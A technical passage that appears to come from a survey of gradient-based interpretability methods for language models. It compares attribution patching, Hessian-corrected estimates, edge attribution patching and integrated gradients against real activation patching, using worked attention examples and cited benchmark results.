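Two forward passes give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, so patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, or 30,000 times fewer. The gap grows with smaller components. Kramár and colleagues note that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

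Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, since one can patch a head at all positions at once and examine single positions only if the effect is large. The saving also matters much less for context tokens, because knocking out each position in a 30-token prompt across all heads and layers takes only 30 forward passes. Gradients become hard to replace when someone wants a separate number for each head and each pair of positions.

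According to Nanda, the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. Nanda recommends using it to find candidate components, then testing those with real interventions. False negatives are more harmful than false positives here, because researchers won't go on to test a component that the estimate missed.

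The formula for $\hat\Delta$ differs from a gradient map in one important respect. A map contains only the gradient, while attribution patching multiplies it by the change that the other prompt would cause. For a single attention score, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = R_{ij}\,(s'_{ij} - s_{ij}),$$

where $s'_{ij}$ is the score on the corrupted prompt. In the earlier three-position example, position 3 had the largest score gradient, −0.27. If its score is the same on both prompts, its estimated effect is zero. If the score of position 1 falls by 0.5, the estimate for that position is −0.075. A score-gradient map thus shows which changes in attention would matter, without showing which of them a particular change of prompt would bring about.

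The choice of prompt on which to take the gradient also matters. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt and estimate noising, while Nanda takes it on the corrupted prompt and estimates denoising. A score-gradient map of an ordinary few-shot prompt resembles the clean version, so it should have the same difficulty as noising when demonstrations can substitute for each other. Attribution patching can't reveal such interactions within a layer, because its estimate for a group of components in the same layer is the sum of their separate estimates.

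### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same idea to connections between components. For the connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_v},$$

where $a_u$ is what $u$ adds to the residual stream and $x_v$ is the input of $v$. Removing the connections with the smallest scores leaves a circuit, a smaller network meant to account for the behaviour. This is edge attribution patching, and it also needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed and colleagues found that it outperformed all existing automated methods, which relied on real patches.

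Zhang and Wang used the gradient approximation to score all 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small over 100 examples in 1.6 seconds. These connections run between components, not between tokens, so even a good circuit may not show which demonstration the model relied on. For instance, if the model used the same heads for all demonstrations, the circuit would be the same whichever one mattered most.

### Splitting the error into two parts

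Zhang and Wang studied how far attribution patching departs from real patching, and why. By Taylor's theorem, the error is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L}{6}\lVert\delta\rVert^3 .$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the activation, and describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The remainder $\Phi$ is everything the first-order and Hessian terms leave out, and $L$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path from $a$ to $a'$. If the patch doubles in size, the first-order estimate doubles, the Hessian term quadruples, and the bound on the remainder grows eightfold.

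The Hessian includes the response of all later layers, which Zhang and Wang consider the main source of error. In three model families, they compared the Hessian with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting for only the neuron's own curvature left an error of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

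They compute the Hessian term without building the full matrix, which would be huge. They take the inner product of the gradient with $\delta$, which is a single number, and differentiate it to get the vector $H\delta$. The inner product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ gives the term they need. On Pythia-410M, a small open model, this raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

The same quantity gives a warning sign, the reliability score:

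$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|} .$$

A score near zero means that the Hessian term would hardly change the estimate. At a score of 1, the correction is as large as the estimate itself and could cancel it or double it. (The score has no connection with the score gradient $R$.)

A single correction can overshoot if the patch is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path into $K$ equal steps and compute a new gradient and Hessian term at the start of each:

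$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \nabla F(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_k)\,\delta \right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta .$$

The bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. For example, five steps reduce it to a twenty-fifth.

For example, if a patch lowers the attention score of "Canada" by 10 in the earlier saturated head, where "Canada" received 0.99 of the attention, the estimates are as follows.

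| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.30 |
| With one Hessian correction | −1.75 |
| With five corrected steps | −3.00 |
| Actual change | −2.96 |

The reliability score is 4.9, a clear sign that the gradient approximation may be inaccurate. One correction still misses about 40% of the effect, because the slope steepens and then flattens as attention moves away from "Canada".

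### How well the correction works in real models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Besides the name task, they used simple facts and sentences about a war that began in a given year, where the model must predict a later year for its end. Their main measure is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table shows some results in percent, with GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, for comparison.

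| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |

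The correction nearly removes the error on the name task in Llama and GPT-2, but barely helps with facts. In Pythia, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error.

Something other than curvature may cause most of the remaining error on the factual tasks. Zhang and Wang also ran a method that averages gradients along the path from $a$ to $a'$ for each head separately. With enough steps, both methods should converge to the true patching effect. On facts, their errors were 40.7% and 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B, and 32.1% and 32.0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Such close agreement between two different approximations means that both have probably nearly converged, which suggests that their remaining error has another source.

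In the headline figures, one correction lowered the median relative error across all heads and prompts in Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.8%. In the table, it lowered the error on the five most important heads for factual prompts in the same model only from 51.7% to 43.2%. Most heads contribute little to any one answer, so a median over all of them is a poor guide to the error on the few that matter.

Large errors in estimated effect size don't always spoil the ranking of heads. Zhang and Wang ranked all heads by attribution patching and by activation patching, then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. On the names task, τ was 0.35 for Pythia-410M, 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.57 for GPT-2 small. The facts task in Gemma-2-2B had the best agreement, 0.72, despite an error above 50% in effect size. The Hessian correction changed these values of τ by at most 0.015.

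Approximation error can matter more for individual heads near the cut-off of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on the name task. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17, less than a quarter of the true 0.77, and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged the head without running a real patch.

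As a general warning, the reliability score flags most bad estimates but also many good ones. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error exceeded 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those it flagged were bad. That is acceptable if a flag only prompts a more careful calculation, but the score would be a poor basis for discarding entries from a map.

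GIM's weak results for single heads depend on the measure. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M that covered all heads, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%.

### A benchmark for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark evaluates the whole circuit instead of each component's score. This is a useful second check because components with accurate individual scores can still form a poor circuit. However, the benchmark's two measures can rank methods differently. On the name task in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits from a path-averaged version of edge attribution patching best preserved the preference for the right answer, scoring 3.29 against 1.28 for the plain version. The plain version's circuits were closer to the full model's behaviour, with a distance of 0.045 against 0.054.

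Zhang and Wang applied their five-step correction to connections and tested the resulting circuits on six combinations of model and task. In five of them, the corrected version did better than both the plain and the path-averaged versions on both measures. In GPT-2 small on the name task, it raised the first score from 1.19 to 2.24 and reduced the distance from 0.035 to 0.025. The exception was the name task in Gemma-2-2B, where its distance was slightly worse than that of the other two versions. More accurate estimates of single effects therefore usually helped to find better circuits. Since the benchmark tests components and connections, these results are only indirect evidence about context tokens.

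### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

Another remedy is to patch a small sample of components and use the errors in their gradient estimates to adjust the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call their version Guided-AP. The adjustment works because the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign.

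In Gemma-2-9B, they allowed 256 real patches for the 14,336 neurons of a layer. They sorted the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates, patched a few from each group, and added the median error of this sample to every estimate they hadn't checked. They used the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. The average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

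The sample has to be representative. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks. The method helps with the many smaller effects, but it gave little help in finding the ten most important neurons, because checking the largest estimates already found nearly all of them.

In a second version, Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from one set of prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on other prompts. On factual tasks in two Qwen models, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79%. On the name task, it increased the error by 52% in one of the models. They suspect selection bias, because they had mostly measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large. They calculated that even where the correction helped, it would take 500 to 2,700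 prompts to save as much computation as it used.

Adding the same number to every score gradient would improve some estimates and make others worse. In a head with a linear readout, the effect of knocking out token $j$ is $R_j/(1-a_j)$, so the score gradient $R_j$ understates it by $R_j a_j/(1-a_j)$. This error has the same sign as the score gradient, and each row contains both signs. Dividing each score gradient by $1-a_j$ corrects for the softmax without extra patches, but not for the response of later layers.

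### Two robot models with opposite results

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by using synonyms, reversing directions like "left" and "right", naming an object not in the scene, or deleting the text. They then patched the attention output of individual layers in the part of each model that generates movements, and measured the change in prediction error.

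The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946 in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the other model, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rank correlations were 0.972 and 0.097 respectively, so the estimates for π0.5 also failed to put the effects in the right order.

Attribution patching made its most serious errors in π0.5 on instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, it estimated effects close to zero or slightly positive, while real patches had strongly negative effects, at least dozens of times larger in magnitude. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, still not statistically significant, so they don't explain the whole failure.

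Activation size alone can't explain the difference between the two models. Nanda had warned that the approximation is less accurate for large activations, and a layer's full attention output is larger than a single head's, but Wulff and Cangelosi patched the same kind of target in both models. The models differ in too many other respects to identify the cause. Robot models also differ greatly from language models given few-shot prompts. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a gradient method validated on one model will work on another.

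### Attention scores need a further step

Zhang and Wang tested heads by patching each head's output, which comes after the softmax, so an error can arise only in later layers. A change to an attention score must first pass through the head's own softmax, so a score-gradient map can have an additional error that these tests don't measure.

Recomputing the softmax, as Kramár and colleagues do for queries and keys, removes this additional error but leaves the one from later layers. The Hessian correction can in principle handle both, since it can start from the score, but the saturated example suggests that it would need several steps. The two errors may also partly cancel, so score gradients may not always be less accurate than estimates for head outputs. The rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.72 therefore can't be used to predict the accuracy of score-gradient maps, or to set a lower or upper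 bound on it.

A knockout lowers a score to minus infinity. The estimate $R_{ij}(s'_{ij} - s_{ij})$ is then infinite unless the score gradient is zero, so finding the full effect requires recomputing the softmax or running a real intervention.

Patching a head's output also captures the effect of changes in its value vectors, which a score-gradient map leaves out. Agreement between the two methods would therefore be hard to interpret even with perfect gradients. A fairer test would replace only the attention scores or weights and keep the values fixed.

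## Integrated gradients

The score gradient of a saturated head is close to zero because it only describes the flat stretch around the actual scores. One remedy is to start from a neutral input, move in small steps to the actual one, and average the gradients along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method as integrated gradients. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of component $i$ is

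$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so all components change together. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point requires one gradient calculation.

The attributions satisfy a property called completeness:

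$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. Plain gradients don't necessarily account for the total change. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, but integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies the distance of 2 by the average slope of ½, which gives 1.

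The baseline represents the absence of whatever one wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image models and an embedding of zeros for text. They recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than its difference from some other value.

### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they distrusted experiments. If blanking out pixels changes a prediction in an unexpected way, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in training. They couldn't find a test that separated these explanations.

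"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes three properties besides completeness. A component that the function doesn't depend on should get zero attribution. Two networks that compute the same function should give the same attributions. The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks should be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Methods that integrate gradients along a path have all these properties, and the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable components alike.

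Methods that average over several paths can also satisfy the axioms, and may give different answers. For example, suppose the function is the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, evaluated at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". A country and its capital in a demonstration may work like this function, since Gemma needs both, so the split of credit between "Spain" and "Madrid" could depend on the method.

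*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that every proof singling out the straight-line path fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. The axioms therefore make integrated gradients consistent, but they don't show that its scores reflect the effect of deleting or blocking a token.

### From uniform attention to the actual weights

To apply the method to a row of attention scores, we can use a baseline in which every score is zero, so all positions get equal attention. The scores at each point on the path are then the original scores multiplied by $\alpha$.

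In the earlier saturated head, "Canada" had a weight of 0.99 and a weight gradient of 3, and a colon had a weight of 0.01 and a weight gradient of 0. Scores of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ and 0 produce these weights. If the later layers respond linearly, the score gradient of "Canada" changes along the path as follows.

| Fraction of the path | Weight on "Canada" | Score gradient of "Canada" |
|---|---|---|
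| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The average gradient is 0.32, about ten times the gradient at the end of the path. Multiplying it by the score gives 1.47. The colon gets zero because its score doesn't change. As completeness requires, the total equals the difference between the head's contribution with its actual weights (2.97) and with uniform attention (1.5).

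Multiplying the final gradient by the score gives only 0.14, a poor estimate of how much the output changes when the scores return to zero. Knocking out "Canada" lowers the output by 2.97. This result and the integrated gradients result are both exact, but integrated gradients compares the head with one that attends equally to both tokens, while the knockout compares it with one that can't attend to "Canada" at all. The two results differ by 1.5, which is what "Canada" contributes under uniform attention.

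Applying the method to attention weights instead of scores changes the result again. Hao and colleagues did this by averaging gradients over scaled copies of BERT's attention matrix, with a baseline of all-zero weights. For this head, their method would give "Canada" an attribution of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97.

The score path is also related to the temperature adjustment of Edin and colleagues. Halving the scores is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 2, so for a linear readout the adjusted gradient is the gradient at the midpoint of the path, up to a constant factor. Multiplying that midpoint gradient by the score gives 1.14, most of the full 1.47.

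Integrating along the path also helps when similar tokens can substitute for each other. Suppose three tokens have scores of 3.9, 3.9 and 0, which give weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Their weight gradients are 1, 1 and 0. The plain score gradient of each of the first two tokens is only 0.005, and removing either one lowers the output by 0.01. Along the path from uniform attention, the output rises from 2/3 to 0.99, and each of the first two tokens accounts for half of this increase, or about 0.16.

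The credit comes from moving both scores together. Returning only one of them to zero would lower the output by just 0.009. Integrated gradients therefore measures some of the joint effect without our having to identify the duplicates first, but only part of it, since knocking out both tokens lowers the output by 0.99.

With many demonstrations, the amount of credit depends on how far the head's attention is from uniform. In the earlier example, ten demonstrations each had a weight of 0.09 and a weight gradient of 3. Suppose that 30 other tokens share the remaining attention equally and have scores of zero. Uniform attention would give the demonstrations a quarter of the total, so the head's contribution rises from 0.75 to 2.7 along the path. Each demonstration gets a tenth of this increase, or 0.195, compared with a plain gradient of 0.027. But if a head attends uniformly, every token gets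 zero credit, even if the head's output would collapse without the demonstrations.

A more awkward problem is that the zero point of attention scores is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every score in a row changes the attributions, even though the weights stay the same at every point on the path. If the saturated head's scores were 0 for "Canada" and −4.6 for the colon, instead of 4.6 and 0, the colon would get the whole 1.47 and "Canada" would get nothing. The result of 1/6 also holds only if the unlike token's score is zero.

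This can happen in real models. GPT-2 adds the same bias vector to every key in a head, which shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount. Removing this bias would change the integrated gradients of the scores, but not the predictions or the plain score gradients. Subtracting each row's average score first would remove the dependence on the bias, but it would split the 1.47 equally between "Canada" and the colon, which is hardly a better account of the head.

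### Why a head attends to a particular token

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses the same path to explain a single attention weight. The output $F$ is that weight, and the attributions go to the earlier components that produced it.

They first write the vector at the attending position as the sum of contributions from the token embedding, earlier heads and feedforward networks. They then use singular value decomposition to find the directions to which the head's query–key matrix responds, and split each contribution along those directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. Signal $c$ adds $c_k$ to the score of each position $k$, and summing these amounts over all signals gives exactly the head's score at that position.

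If $p_k(t)$ is the attention weight on position $k$ after all scores are multiplied by $t$, the credit of signal $c$ for the weight on position $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_c = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_k p_k(t)\, c_k\Big)\, dt .$$

A signal gets credit to the extent that it raises the score of position $j$ by more than its weighted average effect on the row. A signal that adds 5 to every score gets zero credit because a constant shift cancels inside the brackets, which avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero point. By completeness, the credits for a row of $n$ positions add up to the actual weight minus $1/n$.

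Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps and rank the signals by the credit each receives. They remove the top signals, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the uniform share. The removed signals form the explanation. The researchers repeat the procedure for the position that receives the attention, and then for the attention of the earlier heads they have found, which gives a circuit for a single prompt.

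The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from the group's previous method, which used a linear stand-in for the softmax. On the name task, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. The new method also defines its candidate signals more finely, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the integral.

The removals guarantee only that the signals affect one head's attention. But on the name task, Franco and colleagues also found that altering the selected signals changed the model's answers more than altering random ones did. The method could complement a score-gradient map, which estimates which attention weights affect the answer but not what produced those weights.

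### Averaging gradients in attribution patching

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, is the path-averaged version in the benchmark comparisons above. It blends the token embeddings $e$ of the clean prompt with the embeddings $e'$ of the corrupted one, and averages the gradients over $m$ blends:

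$$\hat\Delta_{u\to v} = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')} .$$

The method uses five blends, so it takes about five times as long as the plain version. Averaging the gradients over these blends also allows the output measure to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction, even though that divergence has zero gradient on the clean prompt.

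They scored circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small on a scale from 0, the full model's performance on corrupted prompts, to 1, its performance on clean ones. When the model had to name the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than the plain version's at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, the plain version found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. But on the name task, both methods' circuits stayed around 0.6, while circuits from real activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

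More accurate estimates only partly explain EAP-IG's success. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, always more strongly than plain EAP's, but its total error was not consistently lower. Plain EAP's ranking of all connections agreed better with activation patching. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 connections, which matter most for a small circuit. Integrated gradients might similarly improve a gradient map used to pick out a few important tokens, though Hanna and colleagues scored connections, not tokens.

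EAP-IG moves every input embedding at once, which changes all the internal activations. The formula multiplies each averaged gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate. It usually doesn't, so the scores of internal connections need not add up to the change in output. Hanna and colleagues also discuss a method by Marks and colleagues that blends the outputs of internal components instead. It gave similar results but is slower, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

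One can also move a single component along its path while keeping the others at their actual values. By completeness, its attribution then equals $F(a) - F(a')$, the activation patching effect with the sign reversed. This is exact, but patching the component directly gives the same number in a single forward pass. Like removing one token at a time, this method understates the contribution of interchangeable tokens. In the example with two such tokens, each gets 0.009 when its score moves alone and 0.16 when all scores move together.

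### Large gains in one study, small ones in another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that attribution patching failed in fully trained networks. McCann trained five small two-layer transformers to track nested brackets, then replaced each of ten components with its average activation and measured the change in loss. The correlations between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 across the five networks. With integrated gradients over 32 points, the correlation exceeded 0.9995 in every network.

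McCann moved one component at a time, so the near-perfect correlation follows from a mathematical identity, as the paper states. It confirms that 32 points are enough to compute the integral, but it is not evidence that integrated gradients explains the networks better than real patches do. With ten components per network, only one of the negative correlations (−0.63) comes near statistical significance, so the estimates were probably uninformative rather than systematically reversed.

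McCann's explanation is that the loss is nearly flat around a trained network's activations, which leaves a small gradient dominated by noise. This fits the bracket networks, which were almost always right, because the gradient of a cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model becomes confident. It fits Pythia-70M less well, because a model that small is often unsure of the next token in ordinary text. For Pythia-70M, McCann found correlations of 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. But McCann replaced whole layers in that test, and Nanda had warned that attribution patching works badly for large activations. The Pythia result also rests on only six layers and eight short texts.

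Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found much smaller differences between methods. They studied models that write long chains of reasoning before answering mathematical problems, and looked for the smallest set of steps that still led to the correct answer. They scored each step's influence on a later step by the gradient of the later step's token probabilities with respect to the earlier step's embeddings. They started with the shortest opening part of the chain that was enough to reach the answer, then tried removing steps from least to most influential. They kept a removal only if the model still reached the answer and the shortened chain remained plausible.

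When Nikankin and colleagues ranked steps from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the steps that remained made up 27.8% of this opening part with plain gradients, 29.2% with gradient times input, and 26.1% with integrated gradients, which used five points and the average token embedding as the baseline. Results were similar in the other four models, and they decided that the slight improvement from integrated gradients didn't justify the much greater computation.

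This test isn't very sensitive to the quality of a ranking, because the procedure uses the model to check every removal. Even a random order left only 30.0% of the opening part. The comparison is good evidence that plain gradients are adequate for this procedure, but it can't show that the three methods measure reliance equally well. McCann's test was more demanding in one respect, because it directly compared the estimates with measured effects.

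### Scoring demonstrations

In *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, an ICLR 2025 workshop paper, Datta and colleagues applied integrated gradients to few-shot prompts. They report that the attributions reliably capture the influence of individual demonstrations on the prediction. Later demonstrations generally scored higher than earlier ones, and prompt format affected how faithful the attributions were.

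A position bias in the attributions could come from the model or from the method. Datta and colleagues note that methods without gradients find the same bias, which suggests that the model relies more on later demonstrations. Because a demonstration's score partly reflects its place in the prompt, comparing the usefulness of two demonstrations requires swapping their positions or averaging over many orders.

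The finding is encouraging for gradient methods in general, but it doesn't validate score-gradient maps, because integrated gradients of the input embeddings include the value path, which those maps leave out. The advantage of integrated gradients over simpler methods is also uncertain. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple attribution method best explained how models infer a hidden rule.

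### Baselines, blends and cost

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a black image. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens and average embeddings as possible baselines, and warns that zeros may not be meaningful to the model. The baseline can also be another prompt, as in EAP-IG. Any token that is the same in both prompts then gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model's output depends on it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

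This dependence on the baseline is acceptable if the baseline matches the question. It becomes a problem when someone picks a baseline for convenience and then describes the attributions as each token's importance, without saying which baseline they are relative to.

Integrated gradients also uses gradients at points between the baseline and the input. An embedding halfway between "Madrid" and zero, or between "Madrid" and "Spanish", doesn't belong to any token, so it never appeared in training. The gradients there may describe behaviour that never occurs on real text, and checking completeness can't reveal this, because the attributions add up correctly either way. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to the Shapley–Shubik method, which integrated gradients avoids only in part: it doesn't use that method's mixtures of input and baseline, which may differ greatly from the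 training data, but it introduces blended embeddings instead.

Completeness does help to check whether the path has enough points. If the attributions don't add up to the difference between $F(x)$ and $F(x')$, it needs more. This check is useful with a zero baseline because many models normalise each vector before attention. Halving an embedding may then barely change the first layer's queries and keys, and much of the change in output can occur close to zero, where a few evenly spaced points may miss it.

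If all input embeddings move together along one path, 20 points on that path yield scores for every token in the prompt. If each internal component has its own path, the computation is multiplied by the number of components. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. In their hardest test on smaller models, their multi-step correction was more accurate than integrated gradients and used 3.5 times less computation. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations through interventions, leaves out integrated gradients for language models with 7 billion or more parameters because of memory limits.

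Integrated gradients needs negligible extra compute for a single attention row with a linear readout. The gradients with respect to the attention weights are constant along the path, so one backward pass gives them all, and each additional point requires only another softmax. Compute therefore doesn't rule out integrating a score-gradient map head by head, although such a map ignores how later layers respond to large changes.

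### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness can make an attribution useless for some questions. The theorem covers every complete and linear method. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

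Suppose we want to know how a model's output changes when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value $x_j$. We have two hypotheses about this local behaviour. For example, $h_0$ might be that the output rises with the feature, and $h_1$ that it falls. The theorem makes two assumptions.

1. There is an open interval of possible feature values that contains $[x_j - \delta,\, x_j + \delta]$, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of the interval outside $[x_j - \delta,\, x_j + \delta]$.
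2. For each hypothesis $h$, the class of possible models includes every function that equals $h(x'_j)$ whenever feature $j$ has a value $x'_j$ in $[x_j - \delta,\, x_j + \delta]$, whatever the other features are, and that is continuous and piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, any test that decides between $h_0$ and $h_1$ from the attribution alone satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

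Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly when $h_1$ and $h_0$ hold, respectively. Tossing a coin without looking at the model already makes them sum to 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof changes the model at inputs away from $x$. This lets Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with any given local behaviour and any given attribution value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near $x$ and still have the same attribution. With a single feature, for example, completeness fixes the attribution at $F(x) - F(x')$, which doesn't determine the slope at $x$.

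The plain gradient does not have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. They also show that complete and linear methods fail outside contrived models. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. In experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on questions about local behaviour. Gradients could do better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

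The theorem is much less informative about removing tokens, because a removal is a jump to a baseline rather than a small change around the actual value. If we widen the interval in the first assumption to include a single-point baseline, no probability remains outside the interval and the assumption fails. The second assumption also fails for a single attention head with a linear readout, because a softmax can't produce arbitrary piecewise linear functions. It is more plausible for a whole network, but even then the theorem concerns what an attribution can guarantee across a large class of models, rather than how well it works on a particular model.

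The theorem rules out the common shortcut of reading a positive integrated gradient as a sign that slightly increasing an input would raise the output. The plain score gradient measures that effect, while integrated gradients divides the output's difference from a baseline among the inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This is often practical for a 30-token prompt.

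## Tests that rank attention heads on few-shot tasks

Two experiments by Katz and Wolf provide the most direct evidence about score-gradient maps. In one, they used the maps to decide which attention heads matter for a task. In the other, they added the maps to the model's own attention to change its answers.

### Switching heads back on

In the ranking experiment, Katz and Wolf set the output of every attention head to zero, which ruined the model's accuracy, and then switched the heads back on in a chosen order. They scored each order by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads restored. An order scores well if the heads it restores first are enough to do the task.

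They ran a backward pass on each of 25 examples, measured the size of each head's map by its norm, and averaged the norms for each head. They then restored the heads in order, starting with those whose average norm was largest. They compared this order with a random one, one based on the norms of the ordinary attention maps, and one from causal mediation, a form of activation patching. Their main version of causal mediation sets the output of one head at a time to zero and measures the effect on the answer.

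The tests covered GPT2-xl, OPT-1.3B, GPT-j and Llama2-7B on 21 tasks. In 15 of these, the model had to infer the task from demonstrations. In the other six, the prompt stated the task in words, as in "The capital city of Sierra Leone is". Some of the few-shot results for GPT2-xl are below.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random | Attention norm | Causal mediation | Score-gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
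| Antonyms | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Antonyms | 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Middle word of three | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Middle word of three | 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
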